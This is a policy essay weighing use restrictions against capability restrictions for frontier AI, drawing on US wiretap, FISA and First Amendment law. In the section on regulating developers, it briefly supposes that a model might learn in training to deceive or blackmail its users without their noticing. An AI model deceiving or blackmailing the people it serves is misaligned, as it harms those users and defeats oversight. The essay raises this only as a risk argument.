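# Use-based versus capability-based restrictions for powerful AI systems

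## What is the difference between restricting a use and restricting a capability?

A government that fears harm from a powerful technology can limit what people do with it, or it can limit who may build, own or obtain it. Lawmakers now face that choice over the most capable AI systems. United States wiretap law does both. Section 2511 of the federal criminal code, *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (U.S. Code, 2023), makes it a crime to intercept another person's phone call. Section 2512, the U.S. Code's ban on interception devices, makes it a crime to manufacture, possess or sell a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secret interception. It applies even to people who have never intercepted anything. Either offence can bring five years in prison.

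Section 2511 is a use restriction, which limits what a holder may do with a capability or with what it produces. Section 2512 is a capability restriction, which limits making, holding, buying or obtaining a capability, whatever anyone uses it for. A private detective who orders a bugging device by post breaks section 2512 when it arrives, but he breaks section 2511 only when he switches it on to overhear someone. A man who taps his neighbour's line with an ordinary tape recorder breaks only section 2511.

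Some capability restrictions, called access restrictions, let certain people hold or reach a capability and keep it from everyone else. Section 2512 is one, because it leaves a lawful market in interception devices, with government among the buyers. The U.S. Code exempts phone and internet providers and their contractors when they make, own or sell the devices in the normal course of business. It exempts officers, employees and contractors of the federal, state and local governments on the same terms. Since 1997, sellers have also been allowed to advertise the devices, but only to domestic providers and to agencies with authority to use them.

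### Frontier models and their weights

In AI, the capability is usually a general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and can then perform many different tasks. A model's weights store what it learned in training, as numbers that set how strongly the nodes of its network influence one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run and alter the model. A developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them private and let customers send requests over the internet.

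*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses "frontier model" to mean a model at or near the state of the art. Statutes need a more precise definition. California's SB 53, which the AGORA archive of AI laws reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, counting both the original training run and the developer's later modifications. A rule based on the amount of computation used in training is called a compute threshold.

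One model can serve many purposes because of how developers train it. In the first and most expensive stage, they train it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives it broad abilities that aren't tied to a particular job. Developers then refine the model, and customers put it to use. The same weights can summarise a contract, write software or sort through a stranger's e-mail. Even the purpose of a single request can be unclear. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a question about how best to hack a certain network, which could come from a criminal or from the person responsible for securing it.

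### Where a rule can apply

A surveillance agency owns a tool, collects communications with it, and uses what it collects. The holder of an AI model follows similar steps, and a rule can apply at each one.

| Step | In surveillance | In AI | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having the capability | Owning an interception device | Training a model or holding its weights | Capability restriction |
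| Running it | Intercepting a call | Giving the model a task | Use restriction |
| Using the product | Searching, sharing or relying on the recording | Acting on the model's output | Use restriction |

Section 2511 of the U.S. Code covers the last two rows in separate clauses. One forbids intercepting a call, and others forbid disclosing or using its contents when the person knows, or has reason to know, that they came from an illegal interception. Someone who had no part in the wiretap can therefore still commit a crime by sharing or using the recording.

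Rules on AI fall along the same line. The October 2022 US export controls on AI chips to China, which Anderljung and Hazell discuss, limit who can get the means to train a model. A filter that blocks requests for certain images applies when someone runs the model. A Texas bill, HB 1709, described in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), would have applied at the last step. It would have required companies to assess the impact of AI systems whose decisions affect a consumer's access to services such as banking or insurance.

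Lawyers often reserve the word "use" for the last row. In *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law*, the law professor Kerr (2011) defines use restrictions as rules on what the government can do with information it has already collected and processed. Kerr divides computer surveillance into four stages: collecting data, processing it by machine, showing the results to someone inside the programme, and disclosing them outside the government. A ban on interception regulates collection, so it is not a use restriction under this definition. Here, running the tool also counts as a use, because many rules about conduct with AI apply when a person gives a model a task, and the narrower definition would leave them out.

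The terms used in AI policy only partly match the ones used here. Anderljung and Hazell count content filters and customer checks as interventions on capability, because both come before any misuse has happened. In this report's terms, a filter is a use restriction and a customer check is an access restriction. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast model-based regulation, which targets the technology itself, with use-based regulation, but they prefer rules that cover a company once it spends enough on AI, for instance $1 billion a year on research and development. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) takes the use-based position, recommending that rules target use cases and their impact.

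A law can use a capability as its trigger without restricting any capability. SB 53, for example, applies to models above a compute threshold but does not prohibit anyone from training or possessing one. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and developers of frontier models to report serious incidents to the state.

The comparison between surveillance and AI is inexact in places. A wiretap produces a recording, and a person then decides what to do about it. An AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer, may carry out a task and act on the result without a person deciding in between, which combines two rows of the table into one event. The fields also overlap. An analyst who runs a language model over intercepted messages is both running an AI system and using the product of surveillance. A rule from either field could cover that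 act, though possibly neither was written with it in mind.

### The surveillance statutes

Four pieces of American law come up repeatedly in this history. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and Kerr reads it as limiting how officials get information but not how they use what they got legally. The Wiretap Act of 1968, which contains sections 2511 and 2512, makes interception a crime unless an exception applies, such as a judge's order or the consent of someone on the call. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) sets separate procedures for surveillance that seeks foreign intelligence. Margulies, in *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, traces the act to the excesses of J. Edgar Hoover's FBI. Section 702, added to FISA in 2008, lets agencies require American providers to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad,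 without a warrant for each person.

The current dispute is over Section 702, which targets foreigners. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that it inevitably sweeps up the messages of Americans in contact with them, and that a special court approves the programme's procedures without deciding whom the agencies target. The provision lapsed on 12 June 2026, but according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continued because the court had approved a one-year certification in March and the law lets collection run until a certification expires. McDaniel (2026) explained on the day of the lapse, in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, that providers must still comply. As of mid-November, Congress had not decided whether to renew the power through the annual defence bill.

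### Rules for private users and rules for the state

When a private person breaks section 2511 or 2512, the enforcer and the offender are different parties. The government can prosecute and seize the equipment, though it does not often prosecute under section 2512. TRAC, a service that compiles federal enforcement records, lists two such prosecutions in fiscal year 2026.

When a rule restricts the state, its enforcers may not be independent of those who break it. If an intelligence agency exceeds its authority, the prosecutors who could bring a case work for the same executive branch. One remedy in the Wiretap Act avoids this problem by keeping illegally intercepted calls out of evidence. This gives police who want a conviction a reason to obey, but gives much less reason to an agency that never meant to go to court. Other checks rely on divisions within the government. Courts approve procedures,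 legislators hold hearings, and some laws keep one agency's data from another. Kerr, who calls the government "a 'they' not an 'it'", gives the example of tax returns, which generally stay with the tax authority and which the FBI normally cannot get for criminal investigations.

Capability restrictions often exempt the state. Section 2512 exempts officials, and SB 53, which covers AI, excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. Once the state is exempt from a capability restriction, only rules on use limit what officials can do with the capability, and officials play a large part in enforcing those rules. A private company can add its own limits by contract, through a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of a model, but its position is different when the customer is the government that also regulates it.

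### Durability and its two tests

A rule is durable to the extent that it keeps preventing what it was written to prevent as conditions change over time. A statute can remain in force unchanged and still not be durable in this sense, because the conduct it was meant to stop may continue by some route its drafters never considered.

Technical change is one test of a rule, because a new tool may fall outside the rule's wording or produce the forbidden result by permitted means. The Wiretap Act of 1968 protected "wire or oral" communications, which covered telephone calls and conversations in a room. In 1986 Congress added electronic communications to sections 2511 and 2512, but not to the section that keeps illegal intercepts out of evidence, so that section still protects phone calls but not e-mails. California's legislators evidently expect their AI definitions to become outdated too. AGORA's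 text of SB 53 requires a state department to reconsider the definition of "frontier model" by the start of 2027 and every year after that.

The other test is enforcement pressure, the push from police, military or intelligence bodies to do more than a rule allows. Kerr gives a hypothetical example. After a terrorist threat in 2030, the government makes every subway passenger enter with a fingerprint-activated card, and the system helps catch a group of bombers. The FBI then asks for the fingerprints to solve old crimes. The president agrees, for serious crimes only, and investigators solve murders and rapes but also cases of mail fraud and tax evasion. This is purpose drift, in which a tool or dataset justified for one purpose comes to be used for others. The example is not evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how it can happen without anyone building anything new, and with a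 respectable reason for each extension.

The tests can give different answers for the same rule. Section 2512 exempts the police, so they have no reason to resist it, and their acceptance of it is not evidence that capability restrictions withstand pressure. Any comparison of the two kinds of rule has to account for whom each one bound.

### Why surveillance is a useful comparison

Rules on surveillance and rules on AI are hard to enforce for some of the same reasons, the most obvious being secrecy. People under a wiretap do not normally know it, and section 2511 of the U.S. Code prohibits a phone company that assists with a lawful wiretap from revealing it, except where legal process requires. People whose messages an AI model has read and ranked may be just as unaware. Victims who do not know they are victims cannot complain, so auditors, insiders and the companies that supply the service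 have to discover breaches.

Interception and general-purpose AI are also both capabilities that society wants to keep. The Wiretap Act had to allow for switchboard operators, who sometimes necessarily overheard calls while connecting them, for phone companies checking the quality of their lines, and for the police. Eliminating interception was never an option for legislators, and few people propose eliminating general-purpose AI.

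A rule may also permit far more surveillance once AI makes it cheaper, even if the rule's wording stays the same. In Kerr's account, a surveillance system was once just a person who watched or listened and told others what he had noticed. Computers took over the collecting and much of the processing, and AI is now taking over more of what was left. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, observed in Salon (2026) that an officer once had to sift through Section 702 data by hand, whereas a program can now do it. The cost of an officer's time used to limit how much an agency could learn from records it already held.

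## What are the arguments for each kind of rule?

Kerr's case for use restrictions also starts from the ease of processing data by computer. In his account, computer surveillance collects large amounts of information and combines it. Each item reveals little, but together they can reveal what investigators could once learn only by more invasive means. An agency that may not collect the raw records loses this benefit. Kerr therefore wants the law to allow wide collection where the public need is great and the system works, and to strictly limit what officials do with the results.

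Each of Kerr's four stages carries its own risk. Collection gives the government a copy that it may later misuse. Machine processing can join databases or pick out patterns, but no person has yet seen anything. Kerr thinks the danger grows once an official can look up the results, because he regards human access as a necessary step to abuse. The last stage is disclosure outside the agency, such as when prosecutors play a recorded call in court or an insider leaks a file to the press. Kerr would shift the focus of regulation towards the later stages, especially public disclosure.

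Kerr tests the idea on MONITOR, a subway surveillance programme he imagines for 2030. Its computers give every passenger a colour. Green passengers may travel, yellow passengers may travel but the system flags their movements, and red passengers may not enter. The programme catches its bombers because four yellow passengers enter the same Chicago station within a short time. If collecting travel records had been banned, officials would not have noticed the men, since each had only walked into a station. But the records also let an employee who suspects his wife of an affair mark her yellow and follow her journeys, and another employee loses a laptop holding millions of fingerprints. Kerr thinks a flat rule against giving the data to criminal investigators would have stopped its use from spreading from terrorism to tax evasion cases. For the other abuses, he wants tight data security and harsh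 penalties.

Cases like the jealous husband's have happened. *Extraction, Retention and Use* (2025) reports that employees of the National Security Agency (NSA) used its tools to spy on the e-mails or phone calls of spouses and lovers. MONITOR also shows a weakness in Kerr's reasoning about the stages. A computer turns a red passenger away at the gate even if no official has looked at the record, so a system can do harm at the second stage without a human reader.

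The lost laptop is a harder problem for Kerr, because a rule on what officials may do doesn't bind whoever finds the laptop. He concedes that a government can't misuse evidence it never had, and that a law regulating only later use leaves room for abuse. He accepts that risk for surveillance that works but would shut down surveillance that doesn't.

### Congress or the courts?

Kerr wants Congress to write the limits on how information is used, because he reads the Fourth Amendment as not covering that use. Congress can also build a clear limit into the same statute that grants a surveillance power.

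*Of Diaries and Data Banks* (Krent 1995) makes a constitutional argument for having judges regulate how the government uses information. It argues that the government seizes information when it obtains it, and that what officials do with the information later can make the seizure unreasonable. A seizure would then extend over time, and judges could rule on each use. Kerr calls the argument creative but too far from existing doctrine. Under the law as he described it in 2011, an agency that collects records from a third party, such as a phone company, carries out no search or seizure, so courts would first have to redefine most data collection as a search or seizure. He also doubts that judges could sort reasonable uses from unreasonable ones, because every database and disclosure is different and they have no precedents to guide them.

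Four years later, Kerr himself adopted similar reasoning for one situation. Police with a warrant for digital evidence usually take every computer on the premises and search the contents afterwards, so they end up with files the warrant didn't describe. *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015) is about how to stop such warrants from letting police look at everything. According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Kerr argues that police may take the extra files because they have no other way to find the right ones, but that using the extra files makes the seizure unjustified. He would make an exception for emergencies. This proposal avoids his first objection to Krent, because taking someone's computer is already a seizure.

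In *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* (North Carolina Law Review, 2017), Simmons rejects most such proposals. He examines five possible legal foundations, including a doctrine of "ongoing seizure" and a wider definition of "search" that would cover data processing, and concludes that none can justify most use restrictions. He also thinks the restrictions are bad policy, because relying on them gives lawmakers less reason to tighten the rules on collection, and the government ends up with vast amounts of private data. This objection rests on a point Kerr concedes, and Kerr has no full reply beyond the benefits of the surveillance.

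Lipman (2018), in *Protecting Privacy with Fourth Amendment Use Restrictions*, argues that the Supreme Court has regulated use for years without acknowledging it. In *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court ruled against a hospital programme that passed pregnant patients' urine test results to people outside medicine. Lipman reads the decision as banning that use while implicitly allowing the collection to continue. She expects more such cases because new technology often creates new uses for old data. When police run facial recognition on existing traffic cameras, for instance, a court has no new act of collection to forbid. Where a court could realistically prohibit the collection, Lipman thinks it should rule that the later use made the collection unreasonable. In other cases, she thinks it should treat the use itself as a search.

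Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2018), in *Fourth Amendment Anxiety*, find similar support in *Birchfield v. North Dakota* (2016), where the Supreme Court let police give drunk-driving suspects a breath test without a warrant, but not a blood test. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson interpret the decision as a ruling about information-rich evidence, with implications for how the state may use such evidence as well as how the state collects it.

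These are scholars' readings of decisions that never announced a general power to restrict use, and *Extraction, Retention and Use* still describes the doctrine on data collection as unsettled. For now, the dependable limits on use are mostly statutes. They are less durable than limits the Supreme Court finds in the Constitution, because a later Congress can loosen them by an ordinary vote.

### When is a limit on capability justified?

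Anderljung and Hazell ask when society should limit AI capabilities to prevent misuse, which they define as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes. In their "Misuse Chain", someone acquires the necessary capabilities, misuses them, and causes harm. Society can limit the capabilities, reduce the harm as it spreads, or respond afterwards.

Several parties can act against spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message tailored to one victim. A developer can offer its model only through an online service and investigate customers who keep producing suspicious text, an e-mail provider can screen incoming messages, and the police can prosecute the sender. Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later steps, because whoever intervenes later knows more about what the person did. A developer asked to block phishing has to tell a fraudulent e-mail from an ordinary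 marketing e-mail, often without knowing who will receive it.

Anderljung and Hazell argue that earlier intervention is justified when three conditions hold: later measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and a targeted way to intervene exists. Nuclear weapons illustrate the first condition. Defence against them is difficult and retaliation risks escalation, so states try to keep them from spreading. For the second, they cite DeepNude, an application that removed the clothes from people in photographs. Its harms outweighed its benefits, so society would have lost little from a restriction that destroyed its value. An invisible watermark on AI-generated images meets the third condition because it barely affects honest users and helps social media platforms label or remove harmful pictures.

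Toxin design comes close to meeting all three. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules, and made it reward them instead. Within hours, on a 2015 MacBook, it had produced more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than known chemical warfare agents. Such weapons could do severe harm and are hard to defend the public against. Developers could offer drug-discovery models only as an online service that withholds highly toxic compounds, with an approval process for scientists working on antidotes. But the researchers had built MegaSyn from public data and software, so a determined attacker could build another. Anderljung and Hazell still think it is worth reducing the number of people who can do this, but they expect controls on chemical synthesis to matter more.

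Anderljung and Hazell group the toxin filter with capability limits, but it is a use restriction. Their argument therefore gives less support to an outright ban on building or possessing such models.

To decide whether an intervention is worth its cost, they multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (% true positives ÷ % false positives) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

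The first ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. In the second, true positives are misuses that the intervention catches, and false positives are legitimate uses that it catches by mistake. The "effect" terms measure how much the intervention reduces the harm or value of the uses it catches. The product of the two ratios is the harm prevented per unit of value lost, so a result above 1 means that the intervention does more good than damage. One sentence in the paper inverts the Targetedness Ratio, but the equation fits the rest of the paper's argument, in which a high ratio favours intervention.

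### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 10,000 good uses worth 1 unit each and one misuse that does harm H. A ban prevents the misuse but loses all the good uses. A use rule prevents a share p of the harm but hinders some legitimate work, losing 100 units of value. The table shows the harm prevented minus the value lost.

| Rule | H = 2,000 | H = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | −8,000 | 40,000 |
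| Use rule, p = 60% | 1,100 | 29,900 |
| Use rule, p = 90% | 1,700 | 44,900 |

When the misuse does 2,000 units of harm, the ban sacrifices 10,000 units of value to prevent it, so even a use rule that misses much of the misuse is far better. When the harm is 50,000 units, the ban is better than a use rule that stops 60% of it. If p is the share of harm the use rule stops, the use rule is better only when 50,000p − 100 is greater than 40,000, which means it must stop more than 80.2% of the harm.

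Anderljung and Hazell's formula can be applied to the same numbers. With H at 50,000, the Value Ratio is 5. The ban stops all uses, good and bad, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product is 5. The use rule with p at 60% gives up 1% of the good uses, so its Targetedness Ratio is 60 and the product is 300. Both rules are worth having, and the use rule prevents far more harm per unit of value lost. But society is 10,100 units better off with the ban than with the use rule, because the ban also stops the 40% of a very large harm that the use rule misses. A legislator can use the formula to check whether a rule is better than no rule, but needs the net figures to choose between two rules.

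The use rule is better than the ban when p, the share of the harm it stops, is greater than 1 − 9,900/H, where H is the total harm. If H is below 9,900, the use rule is better even if it stops nothing, because the ban's own losses are so large. If H is 1,000,000, the use rule has to stop more than 99% of the harm to be better.

The comparison depends on durability, meaning how much of its effect each rule keeps over time. If technology changes or agencies find ways around a use rule, and p falls from 90% to 70%, its net benefit at H = 50,000 would fall from 44,900 to 34,900, making it worse than the ban instead of better. A ban can also fail in part. If it stopped only 90% of the harm, it would net 35,000, and a use rule could match it with p at 70.2%.

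### The case for regulating uses of AI

The two sides often have different harms in mind. People who want to regulate AI by its uses are often thinking of harms like fraud, while those who want rules for models or their developers tend to cite biological weapons.

a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from a venture capital firm with investments in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. Someone who hurts another person with a hammer answers for it in court, and lawmakers don't set up a separate legal regime for making hammers. According to a16z, rules on how engineers build models would burden small companies without changing whether a criminal is liable for fraud. The analogy works best where punishment after the event is enough. Congress did create a separate regime for one kind of tool, the hidden listening device, in section 2512. The argument also relies on a prosecutor who is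 willing to bring the case, which is less certain when the offender is a government agency.

A better argument starts from how general the models are. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* points out that the only features common to all of a model's applications are technical ones, such as the model's size, which don't correspond to any particular harm. Rules based on those features end up broad but shallow. Fortune (2026) made a related objection to testing models before release, which is that testers would need to anticipate every harmful task, setting and tool, including tools that nobody has invented yet. Fortune proposed continuous real-world evaluation instead, modeled on the rules for driving and medicine.

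Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that use-based rules face the same difficulty, because legislators have to identify in advance the major risks of each use of a technology that may open up new kinds of activity. A witness before Canada's parliament called this a losing game of whac-a-mole, since people may use one model in health care today and in space exploration tomorrow (openparliament.ca). He wanted rules on the model itself for the most extreme risks and accepted rules on applications for the rest.

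Laws that forbid a harmful result are less exposed to this problem because they don't need to list the tools that might cause it. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which Congress passed before algorithms were common in medicine and which still governs how AI tools handle patient data. This is good evidence that such a law can apply to tools its drafters never foresaw, though it doesn't show how much harm the law still prevents. The Federal Trade Commission's ban on fake product reviews works similarly. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* praises the commission for leaving model developers alone, because a model asked to write a review has no obvious way to distinguish a genuine customer from a spammer.

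In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that a modest AI system in a sensitive setting may do more harm than a powerful one that never leaves the laboratory. They compare this to driving, where a large Ford truck that an experienced driver takes down a narrow street at 10 miles an hour is less dangerous than a small Fiat that a teenager drives at 90. They still accept some technical thresholds, and would let a large amount of computation trigger closer scrutiny of a model's training data and intended uses. Their comparisons with driving and medicine also lend some support to access restrictions, because both fields require a licence. A licence is closer to an access restriction than to a rule on use, since the state decides who may practise before anyone has done harm.

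The practical argument for use-based rules is that governments can effectively regulate only use. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, describes rules on domestic uses, such as hiring, lending and medical diagnosis, as feasible and already in progress. He is much more pessimistic about restraining the development of more capable systems, because people can copy a model's weights in seconds and a data centre training a model looks, from outside, much like one forecasting the weather. He adds that countries have strong military and economic reasons to break any agreement, and that a government enforcing restraint would be asking its citizens to give up better medicine.

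Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a partial answer. They count only five to ten American firms building frontier systems, which each cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce. A government can find and supervise companies of that size within its own borders. Koonin largely accepts this but doubts whether domestic oversight can constrain development abroad.

Some people don't think regulators have to choose between the two kinds of rule. In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) argues that managing risks in the industries that apply AI is as important as managing the risks of frontier models, and that the developers can't do it alone.

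### Free speech

The IEEE Spectrum essay *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* adds a constitutional argument based on freedom of speech. Such arguments rely on American court cases about computer code. In one from the 1990s, the State Department refused Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, permission to share an encryption algorithm he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. If a model's weights are speech in the same sense, a law against publishing them is a form of censorship.

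Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks this reads too much into the cases. The court withdrew the Bernstein opinion before a planned rehearing, and the government then settled. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it. Rozenshtein also distinguishes weights from source code. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas a typical model's weights are billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't interpret.

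Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* extends the reply to what models produce. Its authors disagreed about the merits of SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, but agreed that it did not violate free speech. They argued that a model's output is generally not any person's expression, since nobody at OpenAI means to say what ChatGPT says about, for example, a beetle's mating habits. They expected courts to apply a moderate test, which a law passes if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and burdens speech no more than necessary. Salib, in the Washington University Law Review, likewise gives AI outputs only the weaker protection that covers tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

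Lawfare has also published the opposing view, that language models are a form of "pure speech" and that laws restricting them should face the strictest review. The courts have not resolved this. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) wrote in October that it was still unclear whether weights are speech, and recommended that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they are.

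Even if this free-speech argument succeeds, it does not clearly favour rules on use. Rozenshtein allows that people may have a constitutional right to use AI models, whether or not the weights are protected. Dean Ball, who wrote the developer-based proposal with Ramakrishnan, has gone further. In mid-2026, Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quoted him asking which cases would best show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression. If courts agreed, a restriction on what people ask a model to do could fail for the same reason as a restriction on publishing it. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn that even state laws requiring AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment, with California as an early test.

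### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would direct frontier regulation mainly at large developers, because they think neither uses nor models make a good target. Some dangers arise before anyone uses a model. During training, for instance, a model might develop a tendency to deceive people. Its users would be unlikely to detect this, and the model might deceive or blackmail them. Restrictions on how they use it would not protect them. This is a serious objection to relying on use restrictions alone, and the worked example does not address it, because the harm in that example comes from a person's misuse.

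Rules on individual models miss other dangers. A company might fail to protect a powerful training method from theft by a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also combine models that are relatively safe on their own, such as a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has some. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where an internal failure can make a safe financial product risky overnight. A drug, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product.

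An obvious objection to their spending trigger is that money is a crude measure of danger. A company that finds a cheaper way to build a powerful model would escape the rule. They answer that every trigger is a proxy, and that legislators can follow changes in company spending more easily than changes in training methods. They also say that a spending trigger spares start-ups and lets regulators concentrate on a few firms. Their proposal largely excludes harm that other people do with the technology. They note that many such acts, including identity fraud, are already illegal, and accept that some may need new laws.

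Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, supports the same move for a different reason. Product law deals with harms one at a time, and a company can't defend itself against an injured person's claim by showing how many others its system has helped. Leicht thinks this leaves no way to weigh the large trade-offs that AI creates, and prefers policy that targets the companies and the control of data, computing power and models.

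A developer-based law could include either a use restriction or a capability restriction. Its trigger determines which companies it covers, but Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what those companies would have to do. The law might only require them to report on their safety procedures, or it might forbid them to train certain systems. Either way, it would not necessarily limit a government agency that buys the finished model.

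### Which rules reach further into daily life?

Use restrictions leave inventors alone, but Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has argued that they often regulate far more of life than rules on the technology do. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes him together with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the point further. Mowshowitz says that to regulate use, the authorities have to check on everyone's use of everything, which naturally leads to universal surveillance. In his view, the developer can deal with a rule on the technology, which leaves everyone else free.

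Use-based rules may burden ordinary business activities. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, Texas HB 1709 defined a "decision" so broadly that a company might have had to write an impact assessment for advertising a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or for using a language model to help draft the job description. They worry that such duties would deter companies from adopting AI or leave every decision about it to senior managers.

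Before the Texas bill, Ball replied to Hammond that critics confuse two approaches. The first is to write a rule for each use of AI, as the European Union has done. Its AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. OpenAI had just demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could guess a person's mood through a phone camera, and Ball asked whether it was now illegal in European schools, where teachers may freely read pupils' faces. The second approach, which he preferred, is to apply ordinary laws on conduct whatever the technology, so that fraud is treated the same whether or not the fraudster used AI.

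Hammond agreed in the comments that laws on conduct would be better than the European approach. But he pointed out that they still cover far more people than a threshold that subjects only a few frontier laboratories to oversight, and that Ball had not argued against such a threshold. Ball's distinction does weaken the surveillance objection, because the police can prosecute a fraud that a victim has reported without watching everyone. It helps less where the harm is too great to wait for, or where victims never learn of it. In those cases, a use rule works only if someone monitors what people do, and the comparison with a ban should include the cost of that monitoring. In the worked example, with H at 50,000, a use rule that stopped 90% of the harm would still be worse than the ban if monitoring raised the rule's cost from 100 to more than 5,000.

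## Do limits on surveillance survive new technology?

In the worked example, a use rule became worse than a ban once the share of harm it stopped fell from 90% to 70%. American surveillance law shows how new technology can cause a similar drop. Its rules have become less effective since the 1920s for five reasons. Some rules covered only a particular technique, some depended on the medium that carried a message, and some stopped protecting private records once companies held them. Agencies also began buying information they could not compel anyone to hand over, and surveillance became far cheaper.

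### Wiretaps without trespass

In the 1920s, federal agents investigating Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, tapped telephone lines in the basement of an office building and in the streets near suspects' homes. They listened for months without trespassing on any suspect's property. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that this was not a search, so the Fourth Amendment did not apply. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), explains that the early cases depended on whether officers had physically intruded on private property. That test made sense when an officer usually had to enter a house to find out what people said inside it, but the telephone carried their conversations out to the street. Justice Brandeis argued in dissent in *Olmstead* that the amendment covered every unjustified government intrusion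 on privacy, whatever means officials used.

Congress partly closed the gap in 1934. Section 605 of the Communications Act prohibited people from intercepting a message and divulging it without the sender's permission, and in 1937 the Supreme Court ruled that federal prosecutors could not use evidence from wiretaps that violated it. But the Justice Department interpreted the section as banning interception only when combined with disclosure, so agents could tap a line as long as nobody disclosed the contents outside the government. President Roosevelt approved wiretaps of suspected spies in 1940, and the FBI kept tapping for decades. The section did not cover hidden microphones. In 1942 the Court let agents listen through an office wall with a sensitive receiver, because holding it against the wall involved no trespass.

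*Katz v. United States* (1967) ended a 39-year gap in constitutional protection by dropping the trespass test. FBI agents had fixed a microphone to the top of a public phone booth and recorded Charles Katz's calls. The Court ruled that this was a search even though nobody had entered the booth. *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory* (Tokson, 2026) describes the decision as separating the Fourth Amendment from property law and basing its protection on the privacy a caller was entitled to expect.

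Congress passed the Wiretap Act in 1968. The Act allows wiretaps only for listed crimes, which include drug dealing but not many lesser offences. If federal agents want to tap a suspected heroin dealer's phone, a senior Justice Department official must first approve the application. A judge must then find probable cause, which means the evidence shows a fair probability that the suspect is dealing and that the tap will pick up conversations about it. The agents must also show that the tap is necessary because ordinary methods, such as using informants, have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous.

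The order lasts at most 30 days unless the judge renews it. The agents must practise minimisation, which here means not listening to conversations the order doesn't cover. If the dealer's daughter calls about her homework, they should stop listening. If the agents tap the phone unlawfully, the Act's exclusion rule keeps the recordings and any evidence that came from them out of court.

The drafters also avoided tying the Act to one technique, so police could not get round it by switching from a wiretap to a microphone. In the copy in the CIA's online reading room, the ban on bugging covers any "electronic, mechanical, or other device", subject to conditions such as whether the device sends a signal by wire or radio.

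### Satellites, cables and the origin of Section 702

The U.S. Congress' *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978* (FISA) was much more specific. It generally required agencies to get a court order for anything that met its definition of "electronic surveillance". One clause of the definition covered wire or radio messages to or from a "particular, known United States person" in the country. For everyone else, the need for an order depended on how the message travelled. The NSA could pick up a visiting foreigner's call to London from a satellite signal without an order, but it needed one to take the same call from a cable on American soil.

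The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and international calls moved from satellites to cables. By 2007 the Bush administration was arguing that this shift had accidentally expanded FISA's reach. Officials told Congress that satellites had carried "almost all" transoceanic communications in 1978, and that the law now covered calls lawmakers had meant to exclude. *Modernizing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (Kris 2007), by the former Justice Department official David Kris, found that undersea cables already carried between a third and a half of transoceanic communications in 1978, so the shift was real but smaller than officials had claimed.

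E-mail made a stronger case for changing the law. FISA had never covered a phone call between two foreigners abroad, even if the NSA intercepted it inside the United States, but it did cover their e-mail once a copy was stored on an American server. Kris thought the bigger problem was that agencies often could not tell where a message's senders were, which made a law based on geography hard to apply.

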